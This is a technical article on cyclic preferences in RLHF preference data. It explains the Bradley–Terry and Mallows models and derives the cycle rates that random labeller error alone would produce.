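# Mallows noise as a baseline for cyclic preferences in reward-model data

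## What are cyclic preferences, and why ask how many to expect?

Preferences are cyclic when a person or group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits these choices, because whichever option goes on top loses to one of the options below it. Psychologists have looked for cycles in choices between gambles, and voting theorists have looked for them in elections. Cycles also matter for AI chatbots, because developers train chatbots on large collections of human choices between two responses to the same prompt, and the usual training method cannot represent a cycle.

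Some loops come from slips. A careful person who compares hundreds of pairs will occasionally pick the response they would reject on a second look, and one such pick can create a loop. Other loops may come from people who want different things from a chatbot, and more care would not remove those. A developer who finds loops in a dataset can start to tell the two kinds apart by asking how many loops slips alone would produce.

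### From choices to a score

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people, called labellers, which of two responses to a prompt is better. They then fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Finally, they train the chatbot to write responses that earn a high reward.

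Christiano, Leike and colleagues got this to work on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using contractors who watched pairs of very short video clips and picked the better one. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine. A single ranking cannot contain a loop, so one person's answers can form a loop only if that person judges the pairs one at a time. Combining several people's rankings can still produce a loop.

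Both projects turned choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a labeller picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards under which the labellers' actual choices come out as probable as possible.

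The formula makes the strong assumption that a response has one score, the same for every labeller and in every comparison, and that only the difference between two scores matters. Suppose labellers pick A over B 70% of the time, which is odds of 7 to 3, and B over C 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Under Bradley–Terry these odds multiply, so labellers must pick A over C at odds of 28 to 3, or about 90% of the time. Any other rate for that pair contradicts the model. The formula also implies that the error rate approaches zero as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their contractors, so they added a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however easy the pair.

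Suppose a labeller compares three responses to the question "How do vaccines work?" Response A is the easiest to read and the least thorough, C is the hardest to read and the most thorough, and B is in between. The labeller picks the easier text unless the other is far more thorough. They therefore prefer A to B and B to C, because the gaps in thoroughness are small, but prefer C to A, because that gap is large. Each choice is sensible, and together they form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains cycles in human preferences the same way, with different attributes dominating different comparisons.

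To reproduce these choices, the rewards would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$, which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. A developer can still fit the reward model, but Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that all three responses then get the same reward. The fitted model therefore gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, even though the labeller had a reason for every choice.

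### Three things that go by the name of intransitivity

A triad is a set of three responses to one prompt where the dataset records a choice between each pair. A triad is cyclic if the three choices form a loop, and the cycle rate is the share of triads that are cyclic. Researchers call any such loop "intransitive", but it matters a great deal who made the choices.

If one labeller judged all three pairs, as in the vaccine example, a cyclic triad means that this person's answers contradict one another. The labeller may have made a slip or used a rule of choice that cannot be reduced to a single score. We cannot tell which from the triad alone. We also cannot tell where a slip occurred, because reversing any one of the three choices gives a consistent ranking.

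Often, though, the three choices come from different people. Xiao and colleagues assume that only one labeller judges each comparison, since a second would double the cost, and that the labeller may change from pair to pair. A loop can then appear even though nobody made a mistake or contradicted themselves. Suppose two labellers rank the responses A, B, C and a third ranks them C, B, A. If the first two judge A against B and B against C, and the third judges A against C, the dataset records A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cyclic triad. If all three had voted on every pair, the majorities would have matched the ranking A, B, C, each by two to one.

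A majority cycle is a loop in exactly those votes: several labellers each judge every pair, and the winning sides form a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the standard example, with three groups of equal size. With one labeller for each group it looks like this:

| Labeller | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
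|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

Majorities of labellers can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every labeller has a clear ranking and applies it without a mistake.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, assume that each labeller has a strict ranking, so every cycle they study comes from combining different labellers' rankings. In a simulation with three responses, they found that about 6% of all possible mixtures of the six rankings produce a majority cycle. That figure does not measure how often a single labeller's answers form a loop, or how often loops appear when one answer is taken from each of three people. A "cycle rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which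 of these kinds of cycle it counts.

### Why a raw count is not enough

Suppose a developer finds that 8% of triads are cyclic. Whether that is a lot depends on the baseline. A triad has three pairs with two possible answers each, which makes eight patterns. Six match a ranking and two are cycles, so labellers who tossed a coin for every answer would produce 25% cyclic triads. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish, uses this count as its chance level and tests whether the females do better. A rate of 8% is low compared with coin-tossing, but high compared with labellers who share a ranking and never err, since they would produce no cyclic triads.

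Neither comparison suits people who try to answer well and sometimes fail, and the Bradley–Terry example is more instructive for them. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% and A beats C 90.3%, and the three answers are independent, the loop in one direction has probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.097, or about 5.4%. The loop in the other direction has the same probability, so almost 11% of such triads would be cyclic even though a single score per response fits the population exactly. The scores cannot form a loop $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$, and neither can the rates they imply, but individual answers can. A developer who found that 8% of such triads were cyclic would have fewer cycles than this noise predicts.

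To interpret a cycle rate, however precisely measured, the developer needs a null model, which is a model of the data that contains only noise. It gives the cycle rate to expect from noise alone, and only a departure from that rate needs another explanation.

In a psychology experiment, Kalenscher and colleagues had 30 people choose between gambles, with 20 repetitions of each of ten pairs, and scored each person on a numerical index of intransitivity. The index classified 18 of the 30 as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reanalysed the same choices by fitting explicit models of variable behaviour to each person. A model that permits intransitive preferences fitted best for only seven people. A transitive model fitted 14, and the evidence was inconclusive for the other nine. The index also ranked people incorrectly: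 a transitive model fitted one participant with a score of 0.42 well, while there was very strong evidence against it for another with a score of 0.30.

Brown and colleagues also had to decide what kind of variability to allow. In one of their transitive models, a person's preference changes from moment to moment and their answers match it without error. In another, the preference stays fixed but the answers are noisy. Some participants fitted the first model better and some the second, so "noise" can refer to more than one kind of variability.

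The amount of label noise also differs between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimated the share of wrong labels in common public preference datasets at anywhere from very small to nearly 50%. A fixed threshold for "too many cycles" would make little sense across such datasets.

### Random error and systematic disagreement

A null model for labellers needs a description of an honest labeller, meaning one who reports a sincere judgement that is subject to random error. The error has no preferred direction and might well disappear if the labeller saw the same pair afresh. This definition can include someone with unusual tastes, but it excludes someone who clicks the left-hand response all day.

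Disagreement is systematic when labellers have different rankings and would give the same conflicting answers if asked again. Labellers who share a ranking that differs from other groups' rankings form a faction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one way factions can arise without a clash of values. When the instructions ask for the more "helpful" response, one labeller may take that to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable, and each will apply their own reading consistently.

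Adding labellers reduces random error but does not remove the majority cycle in the table. Condorcet also proved what is now known as the jury theorem: if people judge independently and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. With labellers who are right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. But if each of the three labellers in the table were replaced with a thousand people of the same opinion, every vote would still go two to one, in the same cycle.

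Agreement figures do not show whether labellers apply a shared standard carelessly or consistently apply different ones. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and either explanation could account for the rest. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as "verifiable noise" and models the remaining disagreement as genuine ambiguity. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) stresses that disagreement can reflect ambiguity and a plurality of values, and need not be measurement error. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, lists "Is disagreement noise or signal?" as an open question.

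Ghafouri and colleagues give reasons to doubt that real labellers match the idealised honest labeller. In one dataset, the same person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers looked at 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to identical content, and judged that in 57% of them the person had no real opinion to report. That percentage does not estimate how often this happens in preference data generally, because the data are ratings rather than pairwise choices and the 44 cases were selected for inconsistency. A labeller without an opinion can perhaps be modelled as an honest one with a very high error rate. Errors that tend in one direction are harder to reconcile with a simple null model, which does not assume them. In a second dataset, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful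 on a 100-point scale. Random answering may explain part of that gap, because it pulls average scores towards the middle of the scale.

Strong stochastic transitivity also helps to tell noise from disagreement. It holds if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how worms choose between odours, also describes the moderate and weak versions, which would require at least 70% and 50% here.

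Bradley–Terry always satisfies the strong condition, and so does a fixed error rate around one shared ranking. So if A beats C only 75% of the time, neither kind of noise can fully explain the data, even though no majority cycle has appeared. Checking the condition requires estimating rates from many judgements of the same pair, which a dataset with one judgement per pair doesn't have. Such a dataset can still provide a cycle rate if enough prompts come with three responses and all three comparisons.

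To interpret that rate, we need to know how many cycles honest labellers who share one ranking would produce. Can we get this number from the Mallows model, the standard model of random error around a ranking?

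## What is the Mallows model, and where do its cycles go?

The Mallows model is a probability distribution over rankings. It has one central ranking, and the more another ranking differs from it, the less likely that ranking is. A single number, the dispersion φ, controls how fast the probability falls. The statistician Colin Mallows published the model in 1957, and some people call it the normal distribution over permutations (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024, *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*). When the model is applied to labellers, the central ranking is the order they all share, and each random draw is the order one labeller reports on one occasion.

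### Distance and probability

The model uses the Kendall tau distance between two rankings, which is the number of pairs of items they put in opposite order. The rankings A, B, C, D and C, A, B, D disagree about A and C and about B and C, so their distance is 2. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items that turns one ranking into the other. In this example, C moves up past B and then past A. For $m$ items, the distance ranges from 0 to $m(m-1)/2$, which it reaches when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

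If σ is the central ranking and $d(r,\sigma)$ is the distance from σ to another ranking $r$, the model gives $r$ the probability

$$P(r) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(r,\sigma)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = (1+\phi)(1+\phi+\phi^2)\cdots(1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{m-1}).$$

Each additional reversed pair multiplies the probability by φ. The constant $Z$ is the sum of the weights $\phi^d$ over all rankings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. At φ = 0 only the central ranking can occur, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. Some authors write the weight as $e^{-\lambda d}$ with $\lambda = -\ln\phi$, so a larger λ means less noise.

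Three items have six rankings. If the central ranking is A, B, C and φ = 0.5, then $Z = 1.5 \times 1.75 = 2.625$, and the probabilities are:

| Ranking | Reversed pairs | Distance | Weight | Probability at φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | none | 0 | 1 | 38.1% |
| B, A, C | A–B | 1 | φ | 19.0% |
| A, C, B | B–C | 1 | φ | 19.0% |
| B, C, A | A–B, A–C | 2 | φ² | 9.5% |
| C, A, B | A–C, B–C | 2 | φ² | 9.5% |
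| C, B, A | all three | 3 | φ³ | 4.8% |

No ranking in the table reverses only the A–C pair. Any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or below C, so it reverses at least one other pair.

### Drawing a ranking and comparing two items

With ten items there are more than three million rankings, so nobody wants to draw from a list of them. Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, describe a quicker method called repeated insertion, which Doignon and colleagues introduced in 2004. It takes the items in their central order and inserts them one at a time into a growing list. Item number $i$ goes into position $j$ with probability

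$$\frac{\phi^{\,i-j}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{i-1}}.$$

The new item most often goes to the bottom, its correct place. Each place it moves up reverses one more pair and multiplies the probability by φ. The method starts with A. At φ = 0.5, it then puts B below A with probability 2/3 and above A with probability 1/3. C goes to the bottom with probability 4/7, to the middle with probability 2/7 and to the top with probability 1/7. The ranking C, B, A requires B above A and C on top, which has probability 1/3 × 1/7, or 4.8%, as in the table. The list is a proper ranking after every step, so it can never contain a cycle.

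Reward-model data consist of pairs, so it is useful to know how often a Mallows ranking puts the better of two items first. Mallows worked this out himself, and Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi (2014), in *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models*, restate the result. If the two items are $g$ places apart in the central ranking, the probability is

$$h(g+1) - h(g), \qquad h(k) = \frac{k}{1-\phi^k}.$$

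For neighbours $g = 1$, and the expression simplifies:

$$\frac{2}{1-\phi^2} - \frac{1}{1-\phi} = \frac{1}{1+\phi}.$$

At φ = 0.5, a random ranking puts neighbours in the right order 67% of the time, items two places apart 76% of the time and items five places apart 93% of the time. The function $h$ breaks down at φ = 1, where it divides by zero. *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019) has an equivalent formula that avoids the problem. For items two places apart it gives

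$$\frac{1+2\phi}{(1+\phi)(1+\phi+\phi^2)},$$

which equals 1/2 at φ = 1, as it should when all rankings are equally likely.

Because these probabilities rise with the gap, they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Mallows also assumes that neighbours are the hardest items to tell apart and that all neighbours are equally hard. Bradley–Terry doesn't assume this, so two responses can have almost the same score, and labellers then choose between them almost at random. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that under Mallows no pair can have a probability between φ/(1+φ) and 1/(1+φ), which at φ = 0.5 rules out everything between 33% and 67%. Mallows therefore doesn't fit a dataset where some prompts have two nearly identical responses and others have one good and one terrible response.

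### Where the formula comes from

The formula follows from an account of how a person compares items two at a time. Condorcet gave much of this account in 1785. According to Lu and Boutilier, he supposed that policies have a true ranking from most to least beneficial, and that a voter judges each pair correctly with a probability above one half, independently of the other pairs. For three options, he proved that the ranking most likely to be true is the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the votes. John Kemeny proposed the same rule for any number of options in 1959, and Peyton Young later showed that it still gives the most likely ranking.

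Voting theorists still use the model this way. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) calculates the probability that, when rankings of three candidates follow a Mallows model, the candidate at the bottom of the central ranking beats both others in majority votes. The result generalises Condorcet's jury theorem, which covers two candidates.

The statistical version began with Babington Smith. With Maurice Kendall, he had written a paper on paired comparisons in 1940 that allowed people to contradict themselves. In 1950 he proposed a model of rankings that does not. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, describes it as follows:

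1. Each pair of items has its own probability that a person would prefer one to the other if this were the only comparison.
2. The person compares all the pairs independently, with those probabilities.
3. If the answers fit a ranking, the person reports that ranking. If they contain a loop, the person throws away all the answers and starts again.

This model is flexible enough to allow a person to prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, but A to C only 10% of the time. It is also unwieldy. Ten items form 45 pairs, each with its own probability, and the constant that makes the probabilities of all the rankings add up to 1 is a sum of 3,628,800 products with 45 factors each. According to *On the Babington Smith Class of Models for Rankings* (Joe and Verducci, 1993), statisticians considered the full family computationally intractable, and Mallows studied several simple subclasses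 instead.

One of Mallows's simplifications took the pair probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula. Another had only two parameters, a basic level of accuracy and a rate at which accuracy improves with the gap between the items. If that rate is zero, every pair has the same probability $p$ of being ordered correctly, however far apart the items are in the ranking. People now call this special case the Mallows model.

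To see why, suppose $p = 2/3$ and the true ranking is A, B, C. Imagine that a labeller goes through the three pairs 27 times, and that every outcome occurs exactly as often as its probability predicts. The labeller gets all three pairs right 8 times. The answers fit B, A, C four times and A, C, B four times, with one error in each case. They fit B, C, A twice; C, A, B twice; and C, B, A once. The other six attempts are loops. In four of them, the labeller gets A–B and B–C right and A–C wrong, and in the other two, the labeller makes the opposite choice on every pair. Discarding the loops leaves 21 rankings, of which 8, or 38.1%, are A, B, C. This share and the others match the table for φ = 0.5.

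The general derivation is short. Let $N = m(m-1)/2$ be the number of pairs. A ranking at distance $d$ from the truth requires $d$ wrong answers and $N-d$ right ones, so a single attempt produces it with probability

$$p^{N-d}(1-p)^d = p^N\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d.$$

The factor $p^N$ is the same for every ranking, so it cancels when the probabilities of the surviving rankings are rescaled to add up to 1. What remains is the Mallows formula with

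$$\phi = \frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+\phi}.$$

The dispersion is therefore the odds of an error on a single comparison. A labeller who is right 90% of the time has φ = 1/9, and one who is right 75% of the time has φ = 1/3. (Lu and Boutilier use $p$ for the probability of an error, so their fraction is the other way up.)

### What discarding the loops does

A Mallows ranking never contains a cycle, however large φ is, because the hypothetical labeller behind the model discards any set of pairwise answers that contains one and starts again. Taken literally, the model therefore predicts no cyclic triads within a single labeller's answers. Cycles can appear only if someone combines the rankings of different labellers or includes the discarded answers.

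Discarding loops also changes the error rates. Marden warns that the probability of preferring one item to another in a single comparison is not the probability of ranking it higher. In the example, the labeller puts A above C in 18 of the 27 attempts, or 67%. Two of these 18 are loops, so A is above C in 16 of the 21 remaining rankings, or 76%. For A and B the share stays at 67%, with 18 of 27 before discarding and 14 of 21 after. The difference arises because getting only A–C wrong creates a loop, which is discarded, while getting only A–B wrong still gives a valid ranking. The labeller in the example finds every pair equally hard, so discarding loops is the only reason the Mallows ranking is more accurate about distant items than about neighbours.

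The Mallows story suits labellers who write down a ranking, as InstructGPT's did, because they have to settle any contradictions before they can answer. Even then, nobody can literally follow the procedure for a long list. With ten items, about one attempt in 40 would be free of cycles at 90% accuracy on each pair, and roughly one in 280,000 at 67% accuracy. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, call the model somewhat unrealistic and attribute its popularity partly to the convenience of a single noise parameter.

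This account does not fit a labeller who judges pairs one at a time. Each answer goes into the dataset as soon as the labeller gives it, and the labeller isn't asked to start again when the third answer contradicts the first two.

The spread around a central ranking in a Mallows model can represent differences in taste as well as error. Lu and Boutilier, for example, use Mallows distributions for people whose preferences really do differ, with a separate central ranking for each type of person. A good fit to a set of rankings therefore does not establish that the spread is error.

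### Votes that keep their cycles

The simplest way to allow cycles again is to drop the third step of Babington Smith's procedure, which gives the independent-error model. There is one true ranking, each comparison matches it with probability $p$, and every answer is kept. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) calls this model "noisy comparisons" and presents each pair to the same number of voters, though the voters may differ from pair to pair. Many preference datasets are collected in a similar way.

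The independent-error model uses the same weights as Mallows but also assigns them to cycles. For three items, the cycle that gets only A–C wrong has weight φ, and the opposite cycle has weight φ². Adding these to the weights of the six rankings raises the total from $(1+\phi)(1+\phi+\phi^2)$ to $(1+\phi)^3$, or from 2.625 to 3.375 at φ = 0.5.

The two models also correspond to the two kinds of variability that Brown and colleagues compared in their gamblers. A labeller's preference changes if they draw a new Mallows ranking for each question, but stays fixed under the independent-error model.

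The voting theorists Elkind and Shah go further and let the truth itself be cyclic, because people often judge options by several criteria at once, as the labeller in the vaccine example did. In their model the truth is a set of pairwise verdicts, with or without cycles, and each voter reproduces each verdict with probability $p$. They say the votes may contain cycles too. Voters may have limited powers of reasoning, or may answer many separate questions because there are too many options to rank, or a "voter" may be a whole country or region whose members disagree.

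Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, allow loops in the truth but not in the votes. One situation they have in mind is a group of people with cyclic preferences who must nevertheless hand in a ranking, because the voting procedure demands one. Xia (2020), in *Optimal Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Social Choice*, allows loops in both places, as Elkind and Shah do. This gives four combinations:

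| | Each vote is a ranking | A vote may contain loops |
|---|---|---|
| The truth is a ranking | Mallows model | Independent-error model |
| The truth may contain loops | Azari Soufiani and colleagues | Elkind and Shah; Xia |

Only the independent-error model has the right form for a null model of honest labellers who share a ranking and judge pairs one at a time. If the true preferences can contain cycles, a labeller who never makes a mistake can still produce a cyclic triad, and a developer cannot attribute that triad to noise.

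The term "Condorcet noise" is used inconsistently. Elkind and Shah give "Condorcet noise model" as another name for the Mallows model, but *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (2024) treats the two as different models. In its simulations, Condorcet-noise voters can have cyclic preferences, unlike Mallows voters. Readers of a simulation study that used Condorcet noise should therefore check whether it discarded cyclic preferences.

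Keeping the loops makes much of the mathematics easier, because the comparisons stay independent. Finding the option most likely to be the true best is NP-hard under Mallows, so no known method is fast in every case. Elkind and Shah found a fast method for their model, and Azari Soufiani and colleagues independently found one for theirs. To test whether a given option is the winner, Xia looked for statistical tests at least as powerful as any other, whatever the truth is. Such tests always exist in Xia's model with loops, but only in special cases under Mallows.

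Researchers who fit a Mallows model to pairwise data must decide how to handle contradictory answers. Lu and Boutilier developed the first algorithms for learning the model from arbitrary pairwise comparisons, but they assumed that no person's comparisons contain a cycle and left noisy answers to later work. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) adds a second error parameter, ε. Each user has a hidden ranking drawn from a Mallows distribution, and ε allows the user's answers to depart from that ranking. The Mallows distribution describes how users differ, and all contradictions within one user's answers come from ε.

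### The same φ in a longer list

A value of φ does not stand for the same amount of noise in lists of different lengths. At φ = 0.5, a random Mallows ranking of three items reverses an average of 30% of the pairs. With ten items it reverses 16%, and with a hundred items only 2%. Boehmer and colleagues explain this with a formula for the expected distance from the central ranking:

$$\frac{m\phi}{1-\phi} - \sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{i\,\phi^i}{1-\phi^i}.$$

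For a fixed φ below 1, the expected number of reversed pairs grows at most in proportion to the number of items $m$. The total number of pairs grows roughly with the square of $m$, so the expected share of reversed pairs shrinks towards zero as $m$ increases.

The probability for a given pair does not change when the list gets longer, but a larger share of the pairs are easy to tell apart, because repeated insertion adds each new item at the end of the central order, far below most of the others. In Babington Smith's procedure, a longer list offers more opportunities for a loop, so the person has to discard more attempts, and the few that survive are unusually close to the central order. The independent-error model discards nothing, so with $p = 2/3$ it reverses a third of the pairs on average in a list of any length.

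Boehmer and colleagues recommend that experimenters generally use a normalised version of the model, which Boehmer and others introduced in an earlier paper. It replaces φ with norm-φ, the expected distance from the central ranking divided by its value when all rankings are equally likely. Norm-φ runs from 0 to 1, and a given value means the same expected share of reversed pairs for lists of any length. There is no known formula for converting norm-φ back into φ, but a computer can find φ by bisection. For three items, φ = 0.5 corresponds to a norm-φ of about 0.60. With ten items, the same norm-φ requires a φ of about 0.73.

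They also checked which version fits real rankings, using weekly rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify song charts and Tour de France stage results. In all three, the amount of disagreement between rankings stayed about the same however many items there were, which agrees with the normalised version. The estimated φ was around 0.6 for Spotify charts with 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 for charts with 160, although nothing suggests that listeners are more erratic about longer charts. The original version may still be better where items further down a longer list really are worse, as in published lists of the best smartphones.

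*Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) makes a similar correction by dividing the noise parameter $\alpha$ by the number of items $n$. The weight of a ranking is then $e^{-(\alpha/n)d}$, so φ = $e^{-\alpha/n}$ moves towards 1 as $n$ grows. The model also works with other distance measures, but the constant $Z$ has a simple formula under Kendall tau.

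A developer who works only with triads can keep to one meaning of φ, because every triad has three items. A φ taken from elsewhere can give the wrong reversal rate. Suppose that rankings of ten responses give φ = 0.5, and that each triad is a random selection of three from those ten. The average pair in a triad is then reversed 16% of the time. The three-item formula with φ = 0.5 would give 30%, because it treats the three responses as neighbours in quality.

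## How many cycles does Mallows noise predict?

The Mallows model gives probabilities for whole rankings, but a cyclic triad consists of three separate choices. To get a cycle rate from the model, we have to specify how rankings produce choices. A labeller might use one ranking for all three pairs or a new one each time, and the dataset might contain every answer or only the majority answer for each pair. Depending on these assumptions, the same φ can produce no cycles or make more than one triad in five cyclic.

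Three responses are enough to show this. Let the central ranking be A, B, C, and let $Z = (1+\phi)(1+\phi+\phi^2)$ as before. Two loops are possible. The forward loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) contradicts the central ranking on one pair, A–C. The backward loop (B over A, C over B, A over C) contradicts it on two, A–B and B–C. The cycle rate is the sum of the two loops' probabilities.

| Reading of the model | Cycle rate | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
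|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking per labeller | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fresh ranking for every comparison | $\dfrac{3\phi^2}{(1+\phi)^2(1+\phi+\phi^2)}$ | 19.0% | 25% |
| Independent errors, nothing discarded | $p(1-p) = \dfrac{\phi}{(1+\phi)^2}$ | 22.2% | 25% |
| Majority of three labellers, one ranking each | $\dfrac{6\phi^4}{(1+\phi)^2(1+\phi+\phi^2)^3}$ | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Majority of five labellers, one ranking each | $\dfrac{30\phi^6(2+7\phi+7\phi^2+2\phi^3)}{Z^5}$ | 2.8% | 6.9% |

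### One ranking per labeller

A labeller who answers all three questions from one Mallows ranking cannot produce a cycle, so the within-labeller cycle rate is zero for every φ. The package described in *BayesMallows* (2019) likewise treats each person's pairwise answers as consistent unless the user switches on an error model.

An absence of cycles is therefore not evidence of good judgement. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) study language models as judges of who should get scarce housing or emergency care first in *Can LLMs Rank?*. They describe a method that shuffles the candidates at random and answers every comparison from the shuffled list. Its answers never contradict each other within a run, but its rankings from two runs are unrelated. This method is equivalent to the one-ranking reading at φ = 1.

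Real people who judge pairs one at a time are less consistent. Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data*, played pairs drawn from 12 electronic sounds to 46 listeners and asked which sound in each pair gave a stronger sense of human movement. Each listener judged 30 of the 66 possible pairs, and 37 of the 46 listeners gave answers that no ranking of the sounds fits.

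Those 37 listeners, 80% of the group, each had at least one contradiction. The cycle rate could be far lower than 80%, because a single cyclic triad makes a listener inconsistent and 30 random pairs out of 66 contain about 20 complete triads on average.

To allow for such answers, Crispino and colleagues add a layer of mistakes. Each listener has a personal ranking drawn from a Mallows distribution, and in the simpler version of the model they misreport each pair with the same probability θ. (The ε in *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* does the same job.) Whatever ranking a labeller holds, their answers form a loop in two cases:

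- They misreport only the pair made up of their top and bottom items, which has probability $\theta(1-\theta)^2$.
- They report that pair correctly and misreport the other two, which has probability $\theta^2(1-\theta)$.

The sum is $\theta(1-\theta)$, which doesn't depend on φ. If labellers misreport 10% of pairs, 9% of their within-labeller triads will be cyclic, whether they nearly all share one ranking or each have a random one. At that rate a listener with 20 complete triads would produce nearly two cyclic ones on average, so a little carelessness is enough to make most listeners inconsistent. Within-labeller cycles therefore carry no information about φ, which in this model describes how much people's rankings differ.

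### A fresh ranking for every comparison

Now suppose that every comparison uses a newly drawn ranking. The three answers are then independent, and each has the pair probability from the previous section. A random ranking puts neighbours in the right order with probability $1/(1+\phi)$. It puts A above C with probability $(1+2\phi)/Z$ and C above A with probability $\phi^2(2+\phi)/Z$. The two loops have the probabilities

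$$\text{forward: } \frac{1}{(1+\phi)^2}\cdot\frac{\phi^2(2+\phi)}{Z}, \qquad \text{backward: } \frac{\phi^2}{(1+\phi)^2}\cdot\frac{1+2\phi}{Z}.$$

Over the common denominator, the numerators add up to $3\phi^2(1+\phi)$. Cancelling a factor of $1+\phi$ gives the formula in the table. At φ = 0.5, the forward loop has probability 10.6% and the backward loop 8.5%. The total is 19.0% when the unrounded probabilities are added.

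The algorithm of Busa-Fekete and colleagues compares one pair at a time, and each outcome is an independent draw with the Mallows pair probability. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of methods that find the best option through repeated comparisons, points out that one comparison is not enough when outcomes are random. The Busa-Fekete algorithm therefore repeats each comparison until the higher-ranked item is known with high confidence.

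This reading fits between-labeller triads best. When three people each have their own ranking, their answers are independent draws, so 19.0% of these triads are cyclic at φ = 0.5, even though the within-labeller rate for the same people is zero.

Sometimes two people share a triad, with one judging two pairs and the other judging the third. If the second person judges B–C, there are again two ways to get a loop. The first person can hold the ranking C, A, B while the second puts B above C, or the first can hold B, A, C while the second puts C above B. Together these have probability

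$$\frac{\phi^2}{Z}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\phi} + \frac{\phi}{Z}\cdot\frac{\phi}{1+\phi} = \frac{2\phi^2}{(1+\phi)Z}.$$

When two people judge a triad, the expected rate of cycles is 12.7% at φ = 0.5, exactly two-thirds of the rate for three people, whichever pair the second person judges. No single Mallows rate applies to every triad in a dataset that mixes these arrangements, so a developer would have to calculate the expected rate separately for triads judged by one, two and three people and weight the results by how common each kind is.

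The length of the list also matters. Suppose φ = 0.5 describes rankings of ten responses, and every comparison uses a fresh ranking of all ten. The cycle rate averaged over the 120 possible triads is then only 7.5%, because most triads contain responses that are far apart and easy to order. Ignoring the warning from Boehmer and colleagues about lists of different lengths could therefore change the baseline by a factor of 2.5.

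### Independent errors

In the independent-error model, where each answer is right with probability $p$, the forward loop requires one error and has probability $p^2(1-p)$. The backward loop requires two and has probability $p(1-p)^2$. The sum is

$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

At $p = 2/3$, which corresponds to φ = 0.5, this gives 22.2%, or six cycles in 27 attempts. The hypothetical labeller in the Mallows story throws these attempts away. The rate is 18.8% at 75% accuracy and 9% at 90%.

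Tournament researchers call this the Condorcet random model (*Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, 2018). When $p = 1/2$, each comparison is a fair coin toss.

Because the errors are independent, the expected cycle rate is $p(1-p)$ both within and between labellers, provided that they share a ranking and are equally accurate. If the labellers instead followed Mallows rankings with no added errors, the rate at φ = 0.5 would be zero within labellers and 19.0% between them.

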